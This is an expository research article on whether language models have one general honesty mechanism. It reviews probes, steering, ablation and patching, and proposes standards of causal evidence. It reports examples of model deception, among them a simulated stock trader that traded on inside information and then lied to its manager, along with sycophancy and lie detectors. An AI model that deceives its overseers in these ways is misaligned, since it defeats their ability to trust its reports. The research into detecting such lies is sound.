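# Causal evidence for a single general honesty mechanism in language models

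## Honesty, truth and the tools for reading and changing activations

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits a passage into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. The finished model states many true things and some false ones. Sometimes it states something false because it learned something wrong. Other times it outputs a false sentence even though its internal computations distinguish that sentence from true ones. Some researchers hold that a single internal mechanism governs whether a model is honest, whatever the subject or situation. Testing that claim requires a definition of honesty precise enough to measure, and techniques for reading and changing the numbers a model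 computes.

### Honesty and truthfulness

Truthfulness concerns whether a model's statements match the facts, and honesty concerns whether they match what the model represents as true. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems assert, defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. As Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Representation Engineering*, an honest model can therefore assert something false if it believes it, while a truthful model asserts only what is correct, whatever it believes.

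Nobody has settled whether a program believes things in the human sense, so a test of honesty needs a working definition of belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Each test concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, and others ask neutrally. If the statement under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, it counts as a lie. If the neutral answers contradict one another, the benchmark records that the model has no belief and counts no lie. Across 27 models, training computation correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The correlation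 with honesty is weak evidence that size itself makes models lie, because different companies trained the models in different ways. But the results show that a test of factual accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty.

The benchmark uses only outputs to identify a model's beliefs, so a model that gave the same false answer under neutral questioning as under pressure would pass as honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a system assesses as true. This is a large part of the case for examining models' internals.

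Experiments on honesty also have to distinguish several kinds of false statement. The simplest is the honest error. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a linesman mistakenly tells a football referee that a player is offside, and the referee honestly announces the wrong call. A language model does something similar when it repeats a mistake it learned from its training text.

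Instructed lying is saying something false because the prompt asks for it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) give the example of a model that is told to answer incorrectly, is asked which country Paris is in, and replies that Paris is in Egypt. They class this as compliance rather than deception. The user asked for a false answer and knows it is false.

A language model deceives spontaneously when it misleads a user without being told to. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-4, acted as stock traders in a simulation. A model received inside information, made a profitable trade on it, and then told its manager that it had based the decision on market analysis.

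A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's stated view instead of giving the answer it would otherwise give. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected examples by asking a model science and mathematics questions twice. The second time, a fictitious user claimed expertise (for instance, a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley) and gave an answer. They recorded a sycophantic lie when the model dropped its earlier answer for the user's.

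Confabulation, which many papers call hallucination, means that a model states an invented answer when it doesn't know the real one. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, explain how it can arise from writing one token at a time. A model describing the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine may write "Tiztoutine has a population of". A number has to come next, and if the training text never gave one, the model can only guess.

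Confabulation is hard to classify under the definition of honesty, because the model may not represent anything as true that its answer could contradict. *The MASK Benchmark* does not count such cases as lies. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a wider definition that requires both self-knowledge, meaning the model tracks what it does and does not know, and self-expression, meaning it faithfully conveys what it knows. A model that guesses without admitting it fails this definition. The output alone does not distinguish a confabulation from an honest error. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a widely used model answers a general-knowledge question wrongly, it has more often made the answer up than learned a false belief. If so, honest errors in the strict sense are less common than they appear.

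The same statement can be honest in one context and dishonest in another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test set in which an AI salesperson always gives the same answer, that the T-shirt is polyester and safe for a customer with a cotton allergy. In one version, the model's instructions describe a cotton-free shirt, so the answer is honest. In the other, the shirt is cotton and the model earns a reward for making the sale, so the answer is dishonest. Because the wording is identical, any difference in how the model processes the answer must come from the context.

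### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA3-8B, a small model from Meta). This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Here, an activation is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token.

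Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network works on each token separately. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the contribution of the heads in layer l, numbered k = 1, 2 and so on, as

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_k Q_k Att_k(P_k x_l)

Here x_l is the stream as it enters the layer. P_k maps it to a smaller vector, Att_k brings in information from other tokens, and Q_k maps the result back to full size before the layer adds it to the stream. The formula omits the feed-forward network. Because each head adds its own output to the stream, a researcher can alter one head's output without changing those of the other heads in that layer.

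A direction in activation space is a vector v, usually scaled to length one. The dot product h·v, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far an activation h extends along v. Much research on the insides of neural networks assumes that a network stores a concept as a direction spread over many numbers, rather than in a single number. A truth direction is one along which the activations for true and false statements separate. The simplest way to obtain a candidate is the difference of means, which is the average activation over a set of true statements minus the average over a set of false ones.

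### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off activations. In its usual form it computes

p = σ(θ·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets the vector θ and the number b. A researcher feeds the model statements with known truth values, records the activation at a chosen layer over the last token of each, fits the probe to part of the data and checks it on the rest.

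The vector θ is itself a direction, but it may differ from the one along which the model encodes the property. Marks and Tegmark explain that when a second feature overlaps with truth in activation space, logistic regression, the standard fitting method, tilts θ away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. The tilted probe still classifies well, so the tilt hardly matters for reading, but it matters a good deal when someone adds θ back into the model's activations. In Marks and Tegmark's tests, directions from difference-of-means probes usually changed the model's output more than those from logistic regression, although the probes classified about equally well.

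Researchers usually score a probe by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 3 and 1, and two false statements the scores 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the classes but ranks them in reverse. For example, Bürger and colleagues report a direction with an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on the same statements with "not" inserted. AUROC depends only on ranking, so even a probe with a high value needs a sensible cut-off before it can be used to flag lies.

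### Steering, directional ablation and activation patching

A probe can show that an activation contains information about truth. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change activations while the model runs and compare the outputs.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h' = h + αv

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. With h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the result is (5, 4). The researcher also has to choose which layers and tokens to change and how to scale the push. Marks and Tegmark scale the vector so that adding it changes the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true one. Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. Both use the same vector for every input. Zou and colleagues also compute a new vector for each input by running it under two opposed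 prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They found that this controlled the model considerably better.

Directional ablation removes the component of an activation along v. For a unit vector v,

h' = h − (h·v)v

In the example above, ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). It sets the component along v to zero for every input, but zero is not necessarily a neutral value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the altered vector is not guaranteed to be meaningful in activation space, and reports a model that produced nonsense under ablation. If a model stops lying after an ablation, the researcher still has to check that it can write sensibly and answer ordinary questions.

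Steering gives evidence about sufficiency, or whether changing the candidate mechanism alone is enough to change the behaviour. Ablation gives evidence about necessity, or whether the behaviour fails when the mechanism is removed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both methods to how models decline requests. It treats them as tests of whether a direction is relevant and does not claim that they establish causal mediation.

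Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another and records what changes, so it needs no candidate direction. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two correctly labelled statements, one TRUE and one FALSE, and then the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, which the model had to label. They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. They then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved from FALSE to TRUE. Copying had an effect in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to output its label. The effect at the end of the statement suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there,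 and many later probes read activations at that point. Because patching copies everything a vector encodes, it is better at showing where the relevant information is than what that information is.

### How the idea of a truth direction arose

In late 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to recover what a model knows without labels for the right answers, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each yes–no question into two statements, one for each answer, and searched the model's activations for a direction that gave the two statements probabilities that added up to one but were not both a half. It answered questions somewhat better than the models' own outputs did (71.2% against 67.2% on average). When a string of wrong answers in the prompt cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the accuracy of the direction did not fall. In April 2023,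 Azaria and Mitchell used labels to train a small neural network on activations from true and false statements about five topics. Tested on a sixth topic, it reached average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that this classifier failed on statements containing "not", and concluded that it had learned something that only correlated with truth in its training data. Marks and Tegmark responded in October 2023 with tests on simple, unambiguous statements. They found that in larger models a probe trained on statements together with their opposites also worked on other topics and sentence forms, and that shifting activations along its direction changed which statements the model labelled true. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues traced the failure on negated statements to a second direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements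 and from true to false for negated ones. Separating the two directions gave them a general truth direction with an AUROC of 0.98 on both kinds of statement, though researchers still dispute how far it generalises.

A plausible reason for a text predictor to encode truth is that doing so helps it predict what kind of text comes next. As Azaria and Mitchell point out, a passage claiming that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to continue with a correction, while the true version is more likely to move on to other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy transformer, using data in which true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false near false. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its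 predictions. The toy model does not show whether the same truth direction governs what a chat model asserts to a user.

### Why the number of mechanisms matters for safety

Any argument that a model is safe to deploy relies on a limited set of tests. Developers can check honesty only in the settings that someone thought to construct, where a setting is a type of situation with its own subject, format and reason to lie. Deployed models also encounter settings that nobody tested. Ren and colleagues sorted their pressure prompts into six types and found lies in all of them, so a developer who tested only one type would miss lies in the others.

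If one mechanism governed honesty in every setting, a probe on it could detect lies on subjects nobody had tested, and an intervention that repaired it in one setting would repair it in others. With several mechanisms, a new kind of lie might depend on one that nobody has examined. Based on their own probes, Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on data as varied as possible, and they warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

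Whether models have a single general honesty mechanism matters beyond lie detection, because much other safety evidence relies on models' own statements. Developers ask models what they did during a task, whether they followed a rule, and why they chose one action over another. Those answers are useful only if the model is honest even when it could gain by misleading the developers. If a model's honesty about geography and its honesty about its own conduct depend on separate mechanisms, good results on geography don't show whether it is honest about its conduct.

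## What the claim of one mechanism says, and why probe accuracy cannot establish it

The single-mechanism claim is that one internal quantity determines, in every setting, whether a model's answer matches what the model represents as true. An instruction to lie, a user's opinion and a reward for making a sale can each make a model dishonest, and according to the claim they all do so by changing that quantity.

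This is a claim about causes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for studying neural networks, take a mechanism to be a causal chain from a cause to an effect, and call the steps in between mediators. To measure how much a mediator z matters, a researcher runs the model on an input x and records some measure y of the output. The researcher then repeats the run with z set to a different value and takes the difference, called the indirect effect:

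IE = y(x | z = z₁) − y(x | do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the value of z without intervention, and do(z = z₂) means the researcher sets z to z₂. Let y be 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one. Under the single-mechanism claim, the same z should have a large indirect effect in every setting, and probe accuracy is not part of the formula for that effect.

### Four readings of "one mechanism"

The claim doesn't specify what kind of thing z is. Mueller and colleagues list neurons, attention heads, whole layers, directions and subspaces among the units researchers have used. Four readings of z matter for honesty.

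On the narrowest reading, z is the model's position along one direction in activation space. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the extreme version for truth, in which a single direction at one layer represents truth for every sentence. They would not count a model that stored truth on one dimension but reversed its sign for some subjects as an example, because a researcher would need a different decoding rule for each subject.

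A looser reading allows a subspace of several directions, such as the two that Bürger and colleagues found for affirmative and negated statements. But ten unrelated honesty mechanisms, each with its own direction, would also fit inside one ten-dimensional subspace. The looser reading is therefore informative only if the subspace stays small as researchers add settings, or if the same combination of directions matters in every setting.

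The claim may also be about components, meaning that the same attention heads carry the relevant signal in every setting. Or it may be about computation, meaning that every answer depends on the result of one calculation, wherever in the model that result sits. A single calculation could evaluate "A" and "B" separately and then combine the results, so its result for "A and B" would appear at a later layer than its result for "A" alone. Herrmann and Levinstein use this case to explain why probes might work best at different layers for simple and compound sentences even if the model tracks truth in a uniform way.

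A direction is a one-dimensional subspace, so the direction reading implies the subspace reading. Otherwise, none of the four readings implies another. Suppose one attention head writes the vector (5, 0) when a model lies about geography and (0, 5) when it agrees with a user's opinion. The two vectors are perpendicular, so removing the head removes both signals, while ablating the direction (1, 0) removes only the first. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports a real case in which agreement on opinions uses many of the heads involved in factual lying but a nearly perpendicular direction.

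Now suppose that one head responds to instructions to lie and another to users' opinions, and both write (5, 0). This model has one direction, two sets of components and two calculations. A third model might have one calculation whose result reaches the answer through one head in multiple-choice questions and through a different head in open-ended ones.

The safety arguments for a general mechanism rely on different meanings of "one mechanism". A lie detector can use a single direction even if several calculations write to it. But a repair in one setting can be expected to carry over to others only if they share one calculation, because repairing one of several would leave the rest unchanged.

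### Registering a falsehood and deciding whether to state it

An honest answer takes at least two operations. The model has to distinguish true from false, and the register is the part that carries the resulting signal that a statement is false. The decision is the part that determines whether the output follows that signal.

A model needs a register to lie as well as to tell the truth, so a register that worked in every setting would not be a general honesty mechanism. For example, a model that always names the wrong capital has to distinguish the right one from the rest. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that more true beliefs would help a model whether it aims to deceive or to tell the truth. A model could therefore use one register in every setting but have separate decision processes for responding to instructions, opinions and rewards. Pandey's account of sycophancy as "registered-but-overridden"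 has this form.

A monitor could still use a general register to detect lies by flagging any statement that the model represents as false. The register would not predict when the model will lie, and the monitor would also flag some cases that involve no decision to lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes detecting known falsehoods from detecting deceptive intent, and warns that a falsehood detector might also flag words that a model does not believe but that experimenters force it to output.

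A probe that distinguishes honest prompts from lying prompts could also score well by detecting the instruction rather than the model's decision to lie. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), a model responded to statements under instructions to be honest or to lie, and it sometimes failed to lie when told to. Along the direction that separated honest from lying conditions, activations for failed lies stayed close to those for successful lies, so this direction evidently tracked the instruction rather than whether the model lied. Along a second direction, which separated successful from failed lies, the failed lies resembled honest answers.

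Interventions can separate the register from the decision if the test includes both true and false statements. Let t be the register, with +1 for true and −1 for false. Let d be the decision, with +1 for honest and −1 for lying, and let the answer be t × d, where +1 means TRUE. If the model is honest (d = +1), forcing t to −1 makes every answer FALSE, so only the answers to true statements change. Forcing d to −1 instead reverses every answer. An intervention that moves answers towards the same label for both true and false statements has therefore not changed the decision.

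### A toy example: identical probe results, different mechanisms

Two imaginary models label statements TRUE or FALSE. In the plain setting, the prompt contains only the statement. In the opinion setting, a user first says whether they think the statement is true. Each setting has 100 prompts, half with true statements, and the user's opinion is always correct.

Each activation is a pair of numbers, h = (t, u). The first, t, is 1 if the model represents the statement as true and −1 if it represents the statement as false. The second, u, is 1 if the user called the statement true, −1 if the user called it false, and 0 if the user gave no opinion. A probe reads the sign of t. Both models compute t correctly in both settings, so the probe is right on all 100 prompts in each of the four cases.

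Model A always answers from t, while Model B answers from t in the plain setting and from u in the opinion setting. Because the user is always right, u equals t, and both models give honest answers to all 200 prompts. Neither the probe nor the answers distinguish the two models.

A researcher now steers along the probed direction, subtracting 2 from t for true statements and adding 2 for false ones, which reverses the sign of t and leaves u unchanged. For "Paris is in France", with a user who agrees, the activation moves from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). Model A switches to FALSE, while model B still answers TRUE.

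| Model | Setting | Answer depends on | Probe correct | Honest answers before steering | Answers flipped by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain | t | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| A | Opinion | t | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| B | Plain | t | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| B | Opinion | u | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

A behavioural test could also expose model B if someone wrote prompts in which the user was wrong, because model B would agree with the user every time while the probe's accuracy stayed at 100%. But the researcher would have to guess that the user's opinion is the rival variable, whereas steering t needs no such guess. Steering, however, covers only the settings in which someone tries it, so model A might answer from something else in a third setting. Reversing t also arguably gives model A a false belief that it then reports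 honestly. The flips show that its answers depend on the register, but showing control over honesty itself would take an intervention on a decision variable like d, which this example leaves out.

Similar gaps between probe and output appear in published work. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs a model that always gives the same answer, even though one of its output scores exactly determines the correct answer. A probe can therefore be right every time the model is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap in a trained language model. It looked only at trials in which the model had output the wrong candidate, and trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the right one. In one condition the probe succeeded on 73.9% of those trials, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

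### Other explanations of broad probe accuracy

Researchers train a probe on a finished model's activations, and its accuracy depends only on those activations and the labels. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) identifies this disconnect from the model's own predictions as a main limitation of the method. Interventions that test whether models use what probes find have had mixed results. In one experiment Belinkov describes, researchers used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, so the model did use what the probe had found. In another, removing grammatical properties that probes could read easily did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

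When a truth probe works on many subjects, the model may have a single mechanism, but separate mechanisms that happen to agree on the test data would produce the same result, as they do in model B. Such agreement is hard to avoid because researchers need settled, unambiguous facts to label their data. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that in these data, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners. Adding more datasets of settled facts does not help, since they all share this coincidence. Changing the type of sentence can help. The accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the statements were negated.

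The probe may also detect a signal that the model doesn't use in any answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of mixed data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, since probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when a similar network used random vectors instead. These networks were far simpler than a modern transformer, but a language model could plausibly also learn a truth signal while predicting text and keep it through chat training without its answers depending on it.

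Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested for unused signals in a current model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed it to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and used a truth probe of the kind Bürger and colleagues developed. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a sum of learned directions called features. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE responded to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 shared features, which ranked high on both lists, changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On held-out statements, the gap between shared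 and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

Even the shared features did not control honesty. Across 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from TRUE to FALSE and only 4 from FALSE to TRUE. The model's accuracy under the instruction to deceive was 40% and did not rise. By the test with t and d above, removing the features pushed answers towards FALSE but did not change the model's decision to lie. Tiwari and colleagues also describe the effect as control over the output, not a restoration of honesty.

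Finally, a probe can blend several narrow directions into one that corresponds to nothing the model computes. Suppose a model represents truth in three settings as +1 or −1 along a different axis in each, e₁, e₂ or e₃, with zeros on the other two. A probe with weights e₁ + e₂ + e₃ is right in all three settings, and steering along it also works. Subtracting the blended direction, scaled to length 2, lowers the value on each axis by 2/√3, or about 1.15, which turns +1 into −0.15 and flips the answer. So steering can succeed in every tested setting even when the model has three separate mechanisms. Ablating e₁ alone would reveal the blend, because only the first setting would change. Testing a new setting that uses a fourth axis would also reveal it, because steering would do nothing there. Ying and colleagues suggest that blending may explain why their most general truth direction predicts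 truth well but does not improve a model's answers.

Weak probe results cannot refute the claim either. Ying and colleagues note that even if a general direction exists, a probe trained on one subject may fail on another because it picked up a narrow one. Probes can also miss information that affects the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. Probes recovered the count well from certain final-layer activations, but patching those did not affect the answer.

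### A standard of evidence

Evidence for a general honesty mechanism therefore has to come from interventions, and it supports only the version of the claim that was tested. For example, a successful intervention on a set of heads does not establish that there is a shared direction. Each test also needs a control that applies a change of the same size to random directions or heads. A candidate that passes the tests for sufficiency, necessity and specificity in a single setting is an honesty mechanism for that setting. The remaining steps test whether it is general.

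1. Sufficiency. Changing the candidate alone should turn honest answers into dishonest ones and back again, for both true and false statements. The claim loses support if the answers do not move, or if they move towards one label whatever the facts, as they did in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. Success has a limited meaning here. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that making outputs more or less truthful establishes control over truthful output but does not explain why a model favoured a false answer.

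2. Necessity. When a researcher removes the candidate or holds it fixed, instructions, opinions and rewards should no longer make the model switch between honesty and dishonesty. If they still do, the model has another route to the same behaviour. That usually counts against a single mechanism, but a model might also keep spare copies of one signal. Pandey reports that in 70-billion-parameter models the shared heads were enough to change behaviour without being uniquely necessary. A researcher who suspects spare copies has to find them and remove them together.

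3. New settings. Sufficiency and necessity should both hold in settings that played no part in finding the candidate, with a different subject, format and reason to lie. If the intervention works only where the researchers found the candidate, they have probably found a narrow mechanism or a blend of several. Splitting one dataset into training and test halves does not meet this requirement, because both halves come from the same setting.

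4. Kinds of dishonesty. The candidate should govern instructed lying, sycophancy and spontaneous deception. If removing it stops instructed lies and leaves sycophancy unchanged, the claim shrinks to a mechanism for obeying instructions to lie. A failure on confabulation would count against the claim only under the wider definition of honesty, which includes admitting ignorance.

5. Specificity. The model should keep its knowledge, its fluency and its willingness to answer. An intervention that makes a model incoherent also stops it from lying, and one that makes it contradict every user also stops it from flattering them. Neither would be evidence of an honesty mechanism. Tiwari and colleagues checked for the first problem and found that every output was still a valid TRUE or FALSE after they removed the features, but a one-word answer leaves little room for other side effects to appear.

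6. Replication across models. The same procedure should find a candidate that passes the earlier tests in models of different sizes from different developers. The directions themselves will not match, since each model has its own activation space, so the comparison concerns the pattern of results. If the candidate passes in one model and nothing comparable turns up in others, the finding stands for that model, and the claim about language models in general fails.

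## Whether pushing along a truth direction changes the answer (sufficiency)

A truth direction is sufficient if adding it to a model's activations changes the answer. The usual test is to add the direction while the model reads a false statement and check whether the model labels the statement TRUE.

A count of flipped labels would hide a lot. A push can take a model from near certainty to near indifference without flipping any label, and some models label statements more confidently than others to begin with. Marks and Tegmark therefore measured the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which is the indirect effect divided by the gap that the model shows with no intervention. Let PD be P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the probability that the model gives to TRUE as its next token minus the probability that it gives to FALSE. Write PD⁻ for the average over false statements, PD⁺ for the average over true ones,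 and PD⁻* for the average over false statements during steering. Then

NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

Suppose PD averages −0.8 on false statements and +0.8 on true ones, and steering raises it to +0.4 on the false ones. The effect is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the push had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones TRUE. Values above 1 mean the push overshot, and negative values mean the answers moved the wrong way. The reverse experiment subtracts the direction from true statements and divides the change in PD by PD⁻ − PD⁺. If subtraction lowers PD on true statements from +0.8 to 0, the effect is −0.8 / −1.6 = 0.5.

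A drawback of the division is that a tiny shift of 0.05 also produces an NIE of 0.5 in a model that barely distinguishes true from false, with averages of −0.05 and +0.05.

### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark pushed along a truth direction in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models. Each prompt contained two correctly labelled claims about what a Spanish word means, then a third for the model to label. They added a vector to the residual stream if the third claim was false and subtracted it if the claim was true. They did this over the claim's last token and the full stop after it, in the layers where their patching had shifted the label. They did not change the end of the prompt, where the model is about to output its answer.

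The experiment tested transfer between subjects, because the vectors came from other kinds of text. One training set contained statements placing cities in countries, and another added their negations. Two more compared numbers. The fifth, a control, was non-factual text ending in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token. The table gives the NIE for pushing false claims towards TRUE, then for pushing true claims towards FALSE.

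| Text used to find the direction | 13B, difference of means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 1.01 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
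| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

Pushing along a vector found on statements about cities changed how the model labeled Spanish translations, so the effect is not tied to one subject. The method used to find the vector mattered a lot in the smaller model but much less in the larger one. Marks and Tegmark also tried Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method, which did about as well as logistic regression.

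Probe accuracy poorly predicted how much pushing along the probe's direction changed the answer. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, instead of "larger than" statements alone, made probes more accurate on the Spanish claims, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect on false claims from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

The push also worked better toward FALSE than toward TRUE. In the larger model, every vector from factual statements moved true claims 0.89 to 1.03 of the way to FALSE, but moved false claims only 0.54 to 0.81 of the way to TRUE. One possible reason is that almost any disturbance makes a model less likely to call a statement true. A random vector of the same length would test that, but the comparison did not include one.

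A harder problem is that the difference of means from the control text moved false claims in the smaller model 0.70 of the way to TRUE, even though probes trained on that text do worse than guessing on some sets of true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the Spanish claims are responsible. In that set, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text correlate at 0.95, so a vector that made a claim seem more probable would change the same labels as one that made it seem true. Testing on negated Spanish claims, where the correlation is −0.89, would separate the two explanations.

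The best evidence against the probability explanation comes from the vector found using statements about cities and their negations. Probable statements about cities tend to be true, but probable negated statements tend to be false (a correlation of −0.63), so probability should contribute little to this vector. The vector had the largest effects in the smaller model, 0.85 and 0.97.

These results concern how a model labels a statement somebody else wrote, in a prompt that gives it no reason to lie. In the t × d notation, the vector changes t, which represents whether the statement is true, while d stays at honest. The experiment does not test whether the same vector changes what a model asserts in its own words.

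### Correct tokens against random tokens

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested the model's own continuations rather than labels. They cut a statement just before the word that makes it true or false, as in "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the activation at the last remaining token along the truth direction. A large push disturbs the probabilities of many tokens, so a rise for "Latvia" might have nothing to do with truth. They therefore also tracked the probability of a random sequence of the same length, and pushed both forwards and backwards along the direction.

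Suppose a forward push raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 1.0 and that of the random sequence by 0.4, and a backward push lowers them by 0.8 and 0.4. The forward push favours "Latvia" by 0.6, and the backward push disfavours it by 0.4. The part of the effect that is specific to the correct word is

(1.0 − 0.4) − (−0.8 + 0.4) = 1.0

If the push moved both sequences equally, this quantity would be 0. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad estimated it with a regression, divided it by the standard deviation of the regression's residuals, and took the absolute value. They call the result NIE, for normalised interaction effect, but it is on a different scale from Marks and Tegmark's measure of the same abbreviation.

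Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pooled 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and three subjects (where cities are, what medicines treat, and what words mean). At the largest dose, their own probe had the largest effect, 0.439. They trained it on every token of a statement to distinguish true statements from both false ones and statements about invented things. The method of Bürger and colleagues had an effect of 0.411, and the difference of means had the weakest, 0.155. The effects grew with the dose, as one would expect if the direction were causing them.

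The difference of means did best in Marks and Tegmark's tests and worst here. The two studies differ in the models, the places where the researchers pushed and the outputs they measured, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, no method of finding a direction has yet proved the most effective in general.

The design rules out a vector that raises or lowers every token alike. It does not separate truth from probability, because "Latvia" is both the correct ending and the likely one, while a random sequence is usually neither. A plausible wrong answer such as "Estonia" would be a stricter control. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a direction could score equally well whether pushing forwards along it made correct words more likely or less likely.

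### Why the best reading direction is often a weak steering direction

The best direction for reading truth from an activation can differ from the best one for steering, because a probe's weights also cancel irrelevant variation. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is t + s, where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s reflects something irrelevant, such as sentence length. The second is s alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives t, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1). But true and false statements differ on average only in the first entry, so the difference of means is (2, 0). Steering along the difference of means changes only the first entry, while steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second. If later layers use the second entry to track length, the model then also treats the sentence as shorter.

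Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured what happens between these extremes, using a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class, I is the identity matrix, and the direction is scaled to length one. When λ is small, the direction corrects heavily for irrelevant variation and makes a good probe. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches Δμ. Pushing farther along a direction has larger effects of every kind, so they compared directions at an equal side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences.

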